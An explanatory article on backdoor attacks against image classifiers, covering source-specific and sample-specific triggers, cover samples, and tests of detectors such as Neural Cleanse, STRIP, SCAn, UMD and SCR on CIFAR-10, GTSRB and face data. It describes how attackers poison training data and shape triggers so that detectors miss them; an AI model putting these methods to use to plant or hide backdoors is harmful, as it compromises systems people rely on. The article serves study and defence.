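# Source-specific and sample-specific backdoor triggers, and what tests on CIFAR-10 and face recognition show about universal detectors

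## What is a backdoor trigger, and what do "source-specific" and "sample-specific" mean?

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list. It learns to do this from a training set of labelled pictures. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in the network during training. The attacker chooses a trigger, which is a certain change to a picture, and a target class. When a picture carries the trigger, the network assigns it to the target class. The network handles ordinary pictures about as well as a network without a backdoor, so testing it on ordinary pictures doesn't reveal the backdoor.

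Attackers can insert a backdoor because few people build a classifier entirely by themselves. Most people collect pictures from the internet, rent a training service or download a trained network, and an attacker can tamper with any of these.

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave the demonstration that later papers treat as the starting point. They used a dataset of 8,612 pictures and a network that sorts US traffic signs into stop, speed-limit and warning signs. Their trigger was a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, at the bottom of the sign. They copied stop-sign pictures, pasted the square onto each copy, changed its label to "speed limit", and added the copies to the training set. Training adjusts the network to match the labels, and only the square distinguishes the mislabelled stop signs from the correctly labelled ones, so the network learns to classify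 stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs.

The resulting network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. On pictures without the square, its average accuracy was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a clean network, a difference small enough to go unnoticed. Gu and colleagues then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified the photograph as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

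A patch trigger is a small fixed pattern pasted onto a picture, like the yellow square. It is the simplest kind of trigger, and the kind early detectors were designed to find.

### Corrupted labels and clean labels

The stop-sign attack is easy to notice because anyone who looks through the training set will find stop signs labeled "speed limit". Researchers call this use of wrong labels corrupted-label poisoning, and the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) calls it "dirty-label".

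In clean-label poisoning, the attacker adds the trigger only to training pictures that already belong to the target class, so the labels still match the pictures. In a clean-label version of the traffic-sign attack, the attacker would paste yellow squares onto speed-limit signs, hoping the network learns to associate a yellow square with "speed limit". After training, the attacker sticks the square on a stop sign to try to get it classified as a speed-limit sign.

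*Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2023) defines a poisoning function that takes a picture with true class *y* and returns a picture with the trigger and the label *t*, the target class. The attacker applies this function to pictures with *y* ≠ *t* in corrupted-label poisoning and to pictures with *y* = *t* in clean-label poisoning, which is the only difference between the two.

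Clean-label attacks are difficult because, as *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) points out, a network that can already recognise the speed-limit sign from its digits gains nothing in training from using the square, and will probably ignore it. The attacker therefore has to alter the poisoned pictures so that the network has trouble recognising them but a person still sees a speed-limit sign. The first clean-label attacks did this with a generative model or with adversarial perturbations, which are small computed changes to the pixels that mislead a network. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) says that clean-label attacks need more poisoned pictures and are less successful. However, the 2025 survey describes work from 2023 in which they succeeded often with very few poisoned pictures.

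The survey also classes "feature-collision" attacks as clean-label. In these, the attacker poisons the training set so that the model misclassifies one chosen picture. This usage is looser than that of Guo and colleagues, whose definition always involves a trigger.

### On which images does the trigger work?

Gu and colleagues did not report whether a warning sign with the yellow square would also be classified as a speed-limit sign. In the attack described above, they relabelled only stop signs, and in their results the entry for warning signs with the square is "N/A". The network saw the square only on stop signs during training, but that may not stop it from responding to the square on other signs.

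Taking all the poisoned pictures from one class mostly fails to restrict the trigger to that class. *Demon in the Variant* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) tested this on another set of traffic signs, and the trigger still sent more than half of all pictures that carried it, across all classes, to the target class. By default, an attacker gets a trigger that works on more or less any picture, and restricting it takes extra effort.

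A trigger that works whatever the true class of the picture is source-agnostic. One that works only on pictures from chosen classes is source-specific, and the chosen classes are the source classes. Mo, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Backdoor Detection for Deep Learning via Topological Evolution Dynamics*, state the distinction as a condition on the true class. Write *f*(*x*) for the class that the network assigns to picture *x*, *A*(*x*) for the same picture with the trigger, *y* for the true class and *t* for the target class. Both kinds of backdoor require normal behaviour on clean pictures:

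*f*(*x*) = *y* for every *x*.

A source-agnostic backdoor adds one line:

*f*(*A*(*x*)) = *t* for every *x*.

A source-specific backdoor with source class *s* splits that line in two:

*f*(*A*(*x*)) = *t* if *y* = *s*

*f*(*A*(*x*)) = *y* if *y* ≠ *s*.

With several source classes, *s* becomes a set. The last line is the one that costs effort, and attackers usually obtain it with cover samples: training pictures from other classes that carry the trigger but keep their correct label. (A clean-label poisoned picture also carries the trigger and a correct label. There, however, the label is the target class, and the picture teaches the network to obey the trigger. A cover sample teaches the network to disregard it.)

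Tang and colleagues illustrate the effect with an office face recognition system. When a dishonest system administrator wears the trigger, the system identifies him as the chief executive. It still identifies a colleague correctly if he wears the same trigger, so anyone who tested the trigger only on that colleague would conclude that it does nothing.

These equations describe an ideal backdoor. In real networks, the trigger fails on some source-class pictures and works on some pictures from other classes, and how often this happens has to be measured for each backdoor.

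### Does the trigger change from image to image?

The yellow square is the same in every picture, but a trigger can also differ from picture to picture, whether or not it works only on certain source classes.

Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, give the definition that the field has mostly taken over. Let *G* be the attacker's procedure for turning a picture *x* into a poisoned picture *G*(*x*), and let *T*(*G*(*x*)) be the trigger that this poisoned picture contains. Their Definition 1 calls an attack sample-specific if and only if

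*T*(*G*(*xᵢ*)) ≠ *T*(*G*(*xⱼ*)) for every pair of pictures *xᵢ* ≠ *xⱼ*.

At the opposite end stands the sample-agnostic trigger, for which *T*(*G*(*x*)) is one fixed pattern δ whatever the picture.

In Li and colleagues' own attack, the trigger differs from picture to picture but still works. A separate network, the encoder, hides a short string of text in each picture as faint noise, a method borrowed from image steganography. The string is always the same, but the noise depends on the picture, so no two pictures receive the same noise. The classifier is trained on these pictures with the target label and learns to react to what they have in common.

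Whether a trigger is sample-specific is separate from whether it is visible. Li and colleagues compare their attack with an older one that blends a fixed pattern δ into every picture, *G*(*x*) = (1 − λ)*x* + λδ. A small λ makes the pattern faint, and a person may well overlook it, but the attack is still sample-agnostic because δ is the same each time. Conversely, a sample-specific trigger could be easy to see.

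Definition 1 is also stricter in one way, and weaker in another, than the name "sample-specific" suggests. It is stricter because it requires every pair of pictures to have different triggers. If an attacker picks one of five stickers at random for each picture, two pictures will soon share a sticker. The attack then doesn't meet the definition, even though it has no single fixed pattern. Most papers ignore such cases and classify attacks as either sample-specific or fixed-pattern anyway.

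It is weak because it compares the triggers and is silent about how the network reacts to them. The noise made for one picture may work perfectly well on another. Mo and colleagues, who write "dynamic" for sample-specific, treat this as a further demand on the attack. If *g*(*x*) is the trigger made for picture *x*, and ⊕ means "laid over", they require

*f*(*x* ⊕ *g*(*x′*)) = *y*

for a trigger *g*(*x′*) borrowed from a different picture *x′*. Under this condition each trigger works only on its own picture. The difference matters for defence, because a detector that lifts a suspicious region out of one picture and pastes it onto others can succeed whenever borrowed triggers still work.

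### The four combinations

An attack can be source-specific, sample-specific, both or neither, because the condition on the true class concerns how the network classifies a triggered picture, while Definition 1 concerns how the attacker edits the picture.

Until 2023 the corner with both was empty, at least by Mo and colleagues' account: the source-specific attacks they knew of all used a fixed trigger. They filled it with an attack they call SSDT, for source-specific and dynamic triggers. It trains two networks together, the classifier *f* and a generator *g* that draws a trigger for each picture. Every training step picks one of four tasks at random:

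- classify a clean picture correctly
- send a source-class picture with its own trigger to the target class
- keep the correct class for a triggered picture from any other class
- keep the correct class for a picture that carries another picture's trigger

They tested the attack on datasets including CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs. The classifier assigned 98.40% of triggered source-class pictures to the target class. It correctly classified 93.39% of triggered pictures from other classes and 89.63% of pictures with a borrowed trigger. Its accuracy on clean pictures was 93.68%, compared with 94.50% for a network without a backdoor.

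| | Same trigger in every image (sample-agnostic) | Different trigger in each image (sample-specific) |
|---|---|---|
| Works on images of any class (source-agnostic) | A white square with a cross-line in the bottom right corner, the patch that Li and colleagues used as a baseline | Faint noise that hides a fixed string, computed afresh for each picture, from Li and colleagues |
| Works only on images of chosen classes (source-specific) | A fixed patch trained in with cover samples, from Tang and colleagues | SSDT, in which a generator draws a trigger that works only on its own picture and only in the source class, from Mo and colleagues |

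The attacks also differ in how much the attacker controls. Li and colleagues' attacker can alter only some of the training data, and Tang and colleagues' attacker also works only through the data. The SSDT attacker controls the whole training process, as a malicious supplier of trained networks could, but someone who slips pictures into a public collection could not. Mo and colleagues deliberately chose this as a worst case for detectors. A detector that fails against SSDT may still be good enough for a company that trains its own networks on collected pictures.

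*BARBIE* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) still sorts attacks by these two divisions, and treats the choice between corrupted and clean labels separately.

"SSBA" stands for sample-specific backdoor attack in Li and colleagues, but for source-specific backdoor attack in *CASSOCK* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2023). Li and colleagues' SSBA works on pictures of any class with a trigger that varies, while the baseline SSBA in *CASSOCK* uses one fixed square that works on one class. A detector that "catches SSBA" may have been tested on either attack, so readers who see "SSBA" in a results table need to check which one the experimenters ran.

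### Where a detector can work

A defender can look for a backdoor in the training set, in the finished model, or in each picture the deployed model receives. Each search requires the defender to have different things and produces a different kind of result.

A detector for the training set searches for the poisoned pictures themselves. Guo and colleagues' method does this after training, using each picture's feature representation, which is the vector that the network computes at a late layer, before the final classification. The method groups the pictures of each class by these vectors and checks whether any group looks poisoned. The owner can then delete the suspect pictures and train again. Such a detector requires the training set, which somebody who downloaded a finished network usually does not have.

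A detector for the finished model tests whether the network contains a backdoor. The defender typically has no pictures containing the trigger, and Zhang and colleagues' method uses no pictures at all. Some detectors also identify the class that the backdoor targets, which Mo and colleagues count as a separate, label-level kind of detection. Knowing the target class isn't enough to identify which of the pictures assigned to it are malicious.

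A detector for incoming inputs checks one picture at a time. STRIP, an early example, blends the incoming picture with a series of others and checks whether the predicted class stays unusually constant. With such a detector, the owner can keep using a suspect network and reject only the pictures it flags, but the detector has to check every picture for as long as the network runs.

Papers define these categories differently. Guo and colleagues use "sample-level" to refer only to incoming inputs, but Zhang and colleagues' "sample detection" also covers training images. Guo and colleagues classify SCAn, Tang and colleagues' detector, as a training-set defence, while Mo and colleagues classify it as an input-level one. Both classifications are defensible because Tang and colleagues designed SCAn for either use.

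### What the percentages measure

The attack success rate is the fraction of triggered test pictures that the network assigns to the target class. For a source-specific trigger, only pictures from the source classes count, since the trigger should fail on all others. A high rate therefore doesn't show whether the trigger fails on other classes, which Wang and colleagues also measured. With an ordinary source-specific patch on CIFAR-10, the network assigned 92.84% of triggered source-class pictures to the target class, but also 13.7% of triggered pictures from other classes. That backdoor is therefore only roughly source-specific by the strict definition.

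Wang and colleagues call the 13.7% a "false positive rate", but the phrase means something else in work on detectors. A detector's false positive rate is the fraction of harmless items that it flags, and its true positive rate is the fraction of backdoored items that it flags.

An item may be a picture or a whole network. Mo and colleagues count pictures, while Zhang and colleagues count more than 10,000 networks. The same false positive rate has very different consequences in the two cases. Suppose a training set holds 50,000 pictures, of which 500 are poisoned. A detector with a false positive rate of 5% will flag 2,475 clean pictures, so most of the flagged pictures will be clean even if it also catches all 500 poisoned ones. That may be tolerable, because the owner loses only about a twentieth of the clean data. For a detector of backdoored networks, the same rate means discarding one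 in twenty clean networks.

With source-specific triggers, it isn't obvious which pictures are harmless, because a picture can carry the trigger but belong to a class that doesn't activate the backdoor. Mo and colleagues count such pictures as harmless. Their test set has 4,000 pictures: 2,000 from the source class with the trigger, 1,000 without any trigger, and 1,000 from other classes with the trigger. If a detector flags a picture from the last group, it has found a real trigger, but this counts as a false alarm. That is reasonable if the only aim is to block attacks, but the alarm would be useful to a defender who wants to know whether somebody has tampered with the network.

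Both rates depend on a threshold. Most detectors compute a suspicion score and flag whatever scores above the threshold, so lowering it catches more attacks but raises more false alarms. Mo and colleagues set each detector's threshold so that 5% of clean pictures would be flagged, then compared how many attacks each one caught. The other common method is to compute the AUC, the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold varies. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. The AUC is useful for comparing detectors, but it doesn't show which threshold to use, and a defender has to choose one, often without any known example of the attack.

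Papers also report how much poison the attacker used, with two measures that are easy to confuse. The poisoning rate is the number of poisoned pictures divided by the size of the whole training set. Li and colleagues set it at 10%. The poison share is the number of poisoned pictures divided by the number of all pictures labeled as the target class, including the poisoned ones. Guo and colleagues use the share, which they write as α and call the "poisoning ratio". For the same attack, the share is always larger than the rate, often several times larger, because the target class is only part of the training set.

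Cover samples also make poisoning rates harder to compare. Tang and colleagues report that 2.1% of a training set was contaminated, which includes 2% mislabelled pictures from the source class and 0.1% cover samples. Only the 2% counts toward the poisoning rate as defined here, because cover samples keep their correct labels. Comparing two attacks by percentage requires knowing which samples each percentage counts and what total it is divided by.

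### CIFAR-10 and the two forms of face recognition

Nearly every paper on backdoor detection uses CIFAR-10. The dataset contains 60,000 colour pictures of 32×32 pixels in ten classes, including horses and dogs (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). Each class has 5,000 pictures for training and 1,000 for testing. Because the pictures are small and the classes few, a researcher can train many backdoored networks on the dataset with little compute.

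Face recognition comes in two forms, and the difference matters for backdoors. *SphereFace* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2017) separates them by whether the people in the test also appear in the training set. In closed-set recognition they all do, so each person is a class and recognising a face is ordinary classification. Li and colleagues' face experiment is closed-set. They took the 100 people with the most pictures in a large celebrity collection, 38,000 pictures in all, and split the pictures into training and test sets.

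In open-set face recognition, the people in the test are usually absent from the training set, so the network has no class for them. Instead, it turns each face into a feature vector, and the system measures how close two vectors are. To verify an identity, the system compares two pictures and decides whether they show the same person. To identify someone, it compares the new picture with every face in a gallery of enrolled people.

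*SphereFace Revived* (2021) notes that developers typically train face networks to classify the people in the training set, then test them by comparing pairs of faces. An experiment described only as "face recognition" could therefore involve just the classifier or the comparison as well.

*Toward Open-Set Face Recognition* (Günther, Cruz and Rudd, 2017) uses the two terms differently. It calls a test closed-set if everyone who appears in it is enrolled in the gallery, and open-set if it includes strangers whom the system must reject. A system that compares faces within a fixed staff list is closed-set in this sense, but open-set in Liu and colleagues' sense if its network never saw those people in training. Liu and colleagues' distinction is more useful for backdoors. The equations with a target class *t* and a source class *s* apply directly to closed-set recognition, since each class is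 a person. An open-set system has no list of classes when it compares two faces, so "the target class" must be redefined.

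## How do source-specific triggers work, and why did early detectors miss them?

Tang and colleagues showed that poisoning a single class leaves the trigger largely source-agnostic. They used GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs with 43 classes and 39,209 training pictures. They pasted a small box onto 200 pictures of one kind of sign, labelled them as the target class and trained a network on the result. Averaged over five repetitions, the network assigned the target class to 99.6% of source-class pictures with the box and 54.6% of pictures with the box across all classes.

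Adding more poisoned pictures from the same class raised the rate across all classes only slowly, to 67.1% with 2,000 pictures. The rate reached 95.8% when the 2,000 poisoned pictures came from ten classes.

Tang and colleagues also pasted the box onto random images that belonged to no class. The network assigned at least 98.7% of these to the target class, so the box worked without any features of the source class. In a picture of a real sign, the sign's features compete with the box, which is probably why the rate across all classes was lower.

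### How cover samples restrict the trigger

The network learns such a broad rule because every training picture with a box has the target label. The rule "box means target class" therefore fits the data perfectly, and using the rest of the picture when a box is present would not improve the fit.

Cover samples carry the box but keep their correct labels. A rule based on the box alone gets these pictures wrong, so training pushes the network towards a rule that requires both the box and a picture that otherwise looks like the source class. Tang and colleagues call this the targeted contamination attack, or TaCT.

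A source-specific trigger needs very few cover samples. With 2% mislabelled pictures and 0.1% cover samples (about 40 pictures), the network assigned 97.0% of triggered source-class pictures to the target class, but only 12.1% of triggered pictures from other classes. Without cover samples, single-class attacks of similar size had success rates of around 60% across all classes. Raising the cover samples to 0.6% of the training set lowered the rate for other classes to 4.8%, and adding more hardly helped. The success rate on the source class stayed between 96% and 98%, so restricting the trigger hardly weakens the attack on that class.

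These measurements are a reason to be careful with the term "source-specific". *BadPatches* (2025) applies it to any attack that draws its poisoned pictures from one chosen class. By that definition, the attack with 200 pictures and no cover samples is source-specific, although its trigger works on more than half of all pictures. *DeBackdoor* (2025) defines it as an attack that makes the network misclassify pictures from one victim class, and sets no condition on pictures from other classes.

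### Trigger dominance

The designers of early detectors knew that a trigger might work only on some classes. Tang and colleagues note that the Neural Cleanse and STRIP papers both mention this briefly, without explaining how to carry out such an attack. *The "Beatrix'' Resurrections* (2022) calls it a "partial backdoor" and credits the Neural Cleanse paper with first drawing attention to it. But the detectors relied on a property that source-agnostic triggers have and source-specific ones mostly lack.

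Tang and colleagues call this property dominance. A trigger is dominant if it largely determines the feature representation of any picture that carries it, whatever else the picture shows. The researchers projected the representations of pictures labelled as the target class onto the two directions in which those representations varied most. With a source-agnostic trigger, poisoned pictures from two different source classes overlapped and lay well apart from the real members of the target class. When Tang and colleagues added cover samples, the poisoned pictures mixed with the real members.

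They then tested four detectors on GTSRB networks, using 800 poisoned pictures from one source class and 400 cover samples from two other classes.

For each class in a trained network, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest pattern that makes the network assign any picture to that class. For a clean class, this pattern has to be fairly large because it must override the features of every other class. For the target class of a source-agnostic backdoor, a pattern as small as the attacker's trigger is enough, so the class stands out. A source-specific trigger fails on pictures from most classes, so Neural Cleanse finds a larger pattern instead, much like the ones it finds for clean classes.

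Tang and colleagues trained 1,376 backdoored networks for this test, using each of the 43 classes as the target with 32 different triggers. Across these networks, Neural Cleanse flagged 3,185 classes, of which 89 were real targets, a precision of 2.8%. It flagged 6.5% of the targets (its recall) and about 5.4% of the clean classes, so a target class was barely more likely to be flagged than a clean one.

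A smaller experiment supports the dominance explanation. Tang and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on five networks whose triggers worked on different fractions of all pictures. The larger the fraction, the smaller the pattern Neural Cleanse found. The target class became an outlier when the fraction reached about 50%, which is far higher than the fraction in a TaCT attack.

STRIP works because a dominant trigger still makes the network predict the target class after the picture is blended with others. A source-specific trigger works only alongside features of the source class, and blending in a stop sign or a speed-limit sign makes those features fainter. The prediction then varies about as much as for a clean picture.

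Blending with pictures from the source class should help, but a defender doesn't know which class that is, and a random selection contains few pictures from it when there are many classes. Even when Tang and colleagues gave STRIP the source class, it had to flag 54.2% of clean pictures to catch 95% of the attacks, compared with 75.4% in its normal form. Blending two pictures can obscure the features of both, even when they show the same sign.

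SentiNet finds the region of a picture that contributed most to the prediction, cuts it out and pastes it onto clean pictures. If most of those pictures change class, the region is probably a trigger. SentiNet also pastes noise over the same area to check that the change doesn't come merely from covering the object. A source-specific trigger changes the class of few pictures outside the source class, so it looks like a harmless piece of an image. SentiNet failed even when Tang and colleagues supplied the exact trigger region, which removed the difficult step of locating it.

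**Activation Clustering** looks for poisoned pictures in a training set. It takes the late-layer representations of all pictures in a class, reduces them to ten dimensions and splits them into two clusters. In a poisoned class, the real members and the poisoned pictures should form clearly separate clusters, which a clean class should not have. With TaCT, the representations of the two kinds of picture overlap, and Tang and colleagues found no clear difference between the target class and the clean classes.

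The following table gives each detector's false positive rate on GTSRB when Tang and colleagues set its threshold to catch 95% of the attacks.

| Detector | What it flags | Source-agnostic trigger | Source-specific trigger (TaCT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | classes | 9.4% | 95.3% |
| Activation Clustering | classes | 0% | 77.5% |
| SentiNet | pictures | 0.08% | 82.6% |
| STRIP | pictures | 1.82% | 75.4% |

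All four worked reasonably well on the attack they were designed for, but none was usable against TaCT, though STRIP and Activation Clustering performed better on CIFAR-10 than the others. ABS, a detector based on the assumption that a trigger activates a single neuron, also failed on CIFAR-10, with a false positive rate of 64.3% at the same setting. Two methods for repairing a suspect network lowered the attack success rate only from 76% to 74% and from 98% to 92%.

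### An independent test

Tang and colleagues designed both the attack and a competing detector, so it matters whether others get the same results. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) ran TaCT against the same four detectors and others on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, with mixed results.

STRIP did poorly on both datasets, catching 50.7% of poisoned pictures on CIFAR-10 and 35.9% on GTSRB. SentiNet caught all of them on CIFAR-10 with a false positive rate of 5%. Tang and colleagues had needed a false positive rate of 85.9% to catch 95%. On GTSRB, SentiNet caught 22.1% on average, with a standard deviation of 38.2 points over three runs, which implies that it caught about two thirds of the poisoned pictures in one run and almost none in the other two.

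Neural Cleanse also succeeded on CIFAR-10. Qi and colleagues used it as a complete defence, which finds the trigger and then removes the backdoor, and it lowered the attack success rate from 99.6% to 4.0%. On GTSRB, the attack still succeeded 88.8% of the time.

Qi and colleagues accept the dominance explanation. They say TaCT complicates the link between trigger and target class, which makes the trigger less dominant and the representations harder to separate. Yet SentiNet and Neural Cleanse, which both depend on a trigger that works across classes, succeeded in their CIFAR-10 tests. These results would fit the explanation if the trigger in those networks leaked onto other classes more than it did for Tang and colleagues. That is a guess, because the two groups' attacks and networks may have differed in other ways. A source-specific trigger does not always defeat these detectors, and how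 well they do depends on how source-specific the trigger is.

### SCAn

Tang and colleagues' detector, the statistical contamination analyzer (SCAn), uses information from all classes to test whether any class contains two kinds of picture. It doesn't depend on the trigger being dominant.

The method starts from an idea in face recognition. Two photographs of the same person differ in pose, lighting and expression, and these differences are much the same from one person to the next. SCAn therefore writes the representation *r* of a picture as

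*r* = *μ* + *ε*,

where *μ* is the identity, a vector shared by every picture in the class, and *ε* is the variation, which differs from picture to picture. It assumes that *ε* follows the same normal distribution in every class, with mean zero and covariance matrix *S*. The matrix records how widely pictures of one class spread in each direction, and SCAn estimates it from a small set of clean pictures with expectation-maximisation, a standard procedure for fitting models with hidden quantities.

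A poisoned target class breaks this pattern because it has two identities. The real members have representations *μ*₁ + *ε*, and the poisoned pictures have representations *μ*₂ + *ε*. Nobody has told SCAn which pictures belong to which group, so it begins by assigning them at random. It estimates *μ*₁ and *μ*₂ from these groups, computes the direction that best separates them,

*v* = *S*⁻¹(*μ*₁ − *μ*₂),

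reassigns each picture according to its position along *v*, and repeats until the groups stop changing.

The factor *S*⁻¹ helps explain how SCAn can separate groups that look mixed in a two-dimensional plot. The plot shows the directions in which pictures vary most, where ordinary variation hides a small shift. Multiplying by *S*⁻¹ gives more weight to directions in which pictures of one class hardly differ, where the same shift stands out.

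SCAn then tests whether two groups describe the class better than one. Let *D*(*r*, *m*) = (*r* − *m*)ᵀ*S*⁻¹(*r* − *m*) be the squared distance between a representation *r* and a centre *m*, measured in units of ordinary variation. The test statistic is a likelihood ratio, which under these assumptions reduces to

*J* = Σ [*D*(*r*, *μ*) − *D*(*r*, *μⱼ*)],

where the sum runs over all pictures in the class, *μ* is the single identity fitted to the whole class, and *μⱼ* is the identity of the group to which SCAn has assigned the picture. If splitting the class brings the pictures much closer to their centres, *J* is large.

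Two groups always fit somewhat better than one, even in a clean class, so SCAn judges *J* against the other classes. It first rescales it to *J̄* = (*J* − *k*)/√(2*k*), where *k* is the number of extra parameters in the two-group model. It then computes

*J*\* = |*J̄* − median(*J̄*)| / (1.4826 × MAD),

where MAD is the median absolute deviation of *J̄* across classes, a measure of spread that a few extreme values hardly affect. SCAn reports a class as poisoned if *J*\* exceeds *e*², or about 7.39.

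In Tang and colleagues' tests, SCAn did far better than the four earlier detectors. At the setting used in the table above, it wrongly flagged 0.15% of clean classes on GTSRB and none on CIFAR-10. On ILSVRC2012, which has over a million pictures of general objects, and on faces, the target class again scored orders of magnitude above the clean ones. The team usually estimated *S* from a supposedly clean 10% of the data, but found that 0.3% was enough and that SCAn still worked when up to 17% of those pictures were contaminated.

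Tang and colleagues estimate that when SCAn checks incoming pictures, it must receive about 50 with the trigger before it can detect the attack, so the first attacks would get through.

Attackers can also exploit the comparison between classes by planting many triggers with different targets, so that large values of *J* become normal and no class stands out. With 1% of the data known to be clean, SCAn began to miss some targets at eight triggers. More clean data helped as long as fewer than half of the classes were targets. Beyond that point the median comes from a poisoned class, but the attack also becomes less effective. On ILSVRC2012, the network's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 71.1%, and the attack success rate fell from 99.3% to 58.4%.

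Tang and colleagues also let an attacker adjust the trigger step by step to lower *J*\*, retraining the network each time. After 10,000 steps and a month on two graphics processors, *J*\* had not fallen meaningfully. This attacker could query the detector but had no access to the network's parameters, so the result doesn't cover an attacker who controls training.

The assumption about variation is more questionable. Tang and colleagues present SCAn for tasks where it plausibly holds, such as recognising faces and traffic signs. Everyone can smile or turn their head, and every sign can be in shade. The assumption is less natural for general objects, since a plane can't curl up like a dog. Tang and colleagues' good results on CIFAR-10 suggest that it needn't hold exactly, though SCAn did much worse on that dataset in later comparisons. In *CASSOCK*, Wang and colleagues also report source-specific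 attacks that SCAn detects less well.

### Searching for pairs of classes

A defender who has only the trained network can't search the training set with SCAn. They could instead repeat the Neural Cleanse search for each pair of source and target classes, so that the pattern only has to work on one source class. Tang and colleagues thought this impractical because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of classes. CIFAR-10 has 90 ordered pairs and GTSRB has 1,806, while a face dataset with hundreds of thousands of people has far too many to search.

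*UMD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) uses this approach for smaller tasks. It addresses a broader family of attacks, in which one trigger sends several source classes to target classes that may differ. For instance, the same trigger might make a model classify dogs as horses and planes as ships.

UMD first computes a small pattern for every pair of classes, using 10 or 20 clean pictures per class. The pattern's size alone can't identify a backdoor, because even in clean networks a tiny change is enough to cause misclassification between some pairs. When Xiang and colleagues tried a version that relied only on size, it flagged all ten of their clean networks.

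UMD therefore also measures transferability. It pastes the pattern computed for one pair onto pictures from the source class of a second pair, then measures the fraction that the network assigns to the second pair's target class. If both pairs belong to the same backdoor, this fraction should be high, because both patterns approximate the attacker's trigger. Patterns that exploit an accidental weakness between two classes are less likely to transfer. UMD groups the pairs whose patterns transfer to one another, and reports a backdoor if the patterns in the group are also unusually small.

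On CIFAR-10, UMD detected an average of 91% of the backdoored networks across five arrangements of source and target classes, compared with 31% for Neural Cleanse. K-Arm, the best of the other detectors, reached 74%, although Xiang and colleagues had set its threshold using known examples. UMD wrongly flagged 10% of clean networks.

Most of these attacks involved several pairs. TaCT with one source class has only one, but UMD always looks for at least two. UMD still detected eight out of ten single-pair attacks on CIFAR-10. Xiang and colleagues attribute this to "collateral damage", meaning that the trigger also works on some classes the attacker did not choose, which provides the additional pairs. Cover samples are meant to reduce this effect, so an attacker who used enough of them might leave UMD with a single pair and nothing to compare it with.

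### Results from 2025 and 2026

Leakage remains a problem for attackers in spiking neural networks, a newer kind of network that processes brief pulses instead of continuous values. *T-Backdoor* (2026) tests source-specific triggers on these networks, using a version of CIFAR-10 recorded with an event camera. With three source classes, the attack success rate was between 79% and 84%, depending on the trigger. The trigger also worked on 27% to 41% of pictures from other classes, several times the leakage that Tang and colleagues measured on traffic signs. The paper concludes that the training procedure needs further changes before the attack works well in this setting.

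On ordinary image classifiers, TaCT still defeats some recent detectors. In *SCR*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared nine methods for finding poisoned training pictures, including FLARE and PSBD, both published in 2025. On CIFAR-10, with 2% poisoned pictures and 3% cover samples, FLARE found 88.1% of the poisoned pictures and PSBD found 98.2%, although PSBD also flagged 17% of the clean ones. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, FLARE found none and PSBD found 2.8%. Yang and colleagues also used a lower poisoning rate on CIFAR-100, 0.5%, so the comparison doesn't show whether the larger number of classes or the lower rate caused the drop.

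Their own detector, SCR, drops the assumption that all classes vary in the same way. For each suspect picture, it finds the weighted average of clean representations from the same class that is closest to the picture's representation, then subtracts it. This leaves the part of the representation that the clean ones can't reproduce. That remainder may also be large for an unusual clean picture, so SCR checks whether many pictures in the class have remainders that point in the same direction, as they should if they share a trigger.

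SCR found 99.8% of the TaCT pictures on CIFAR-10 and all of them on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, another dataset of general objects. Its false positive rate was 5.94% on CIFAR-10, so most of the pictures it flagged there were clean. The rate was below 1% on the other two datasets.

The defender needs 30 pictures per class that are known to be clean, which is demanding for a dataset with thousands of classes. SCR also identifies the poisoned class by comparing it with the others, and Yang and colleagues designed and tested it only for attacks with a single target. They leave backdoors with several targets to future work. Xiang and colleagues built UMD for that kind of backdoor.

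## How do sample-specific triggers work, and how specific are they?

In a TaCT attack, the trigger is the same small box in every picture, and whether it works depends on the picture's class. In a sample-specific attack, the trigger itself changes from picture to picture. The best-known attacks use a network that generates a new pattern for each picture, or a hidden string that is turned into different noise in each one. Some researchers also count a third attack, a slight warp that shifts the pixels of every picture in the same way. All of these attacks keep something constant across pictures, which a detector can look for, because the classifier has to learn a rule that also works on pictures it has never seen.

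### A generator that draws the trigger

Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, train a generator *g* together with the classifier. For each picture *x*, the generator produces a pattern *p*, and a second small network produces a mask *m* that sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel. The triggered picture is

*x* ⊙ (1 − *m*) + *p* ⊙ *m*,

where ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel.

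Without further pressure, the generator settles on one pattern for all pictures, and the attack becomes an ordinary fixed-trigger backdoor. Nguyen and Tran prevent this with two additions to the training. The first is a penalty,

‖*x* − *x′*‖ / ‖*g*(*x*) − *g*(*x′*)‖,

which grows when two different pictures receive similar patterns. The second is a set of cover samples, about one training picture in ten, that carry triggers made for other pictures.

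On CIFAR-10, the network assigned 99.32% of triggered pictures to the target class. It correctly classified 88.16% of pictures carrying a trigger made for a different picture, compared with 94.65% of clean ones. On GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs, it correctly classified 96.80% of pictures carrying another picture's trigger.

Nguyen and Tran also trained a CIFAR-10 network with the penalty but without the borrowed triggers. Its accuracy on pictures with a borrowed trigger was about 10%, which is what a network scores if it assigns everything to one of ten classes. The penalty still pushed the generator to vary its patterns, but any pattern worked on any picture. Neural Cleanse, which searches for one small pattern that works on all pictures, caught this network with an anomaly index of 9.43 against a threshold of 2, but missed the network trained with both the penalty and borrowed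 triggers. The triggers therefore had to fail on other pictures, as well as vary in form, to evade Neural Cleanse.

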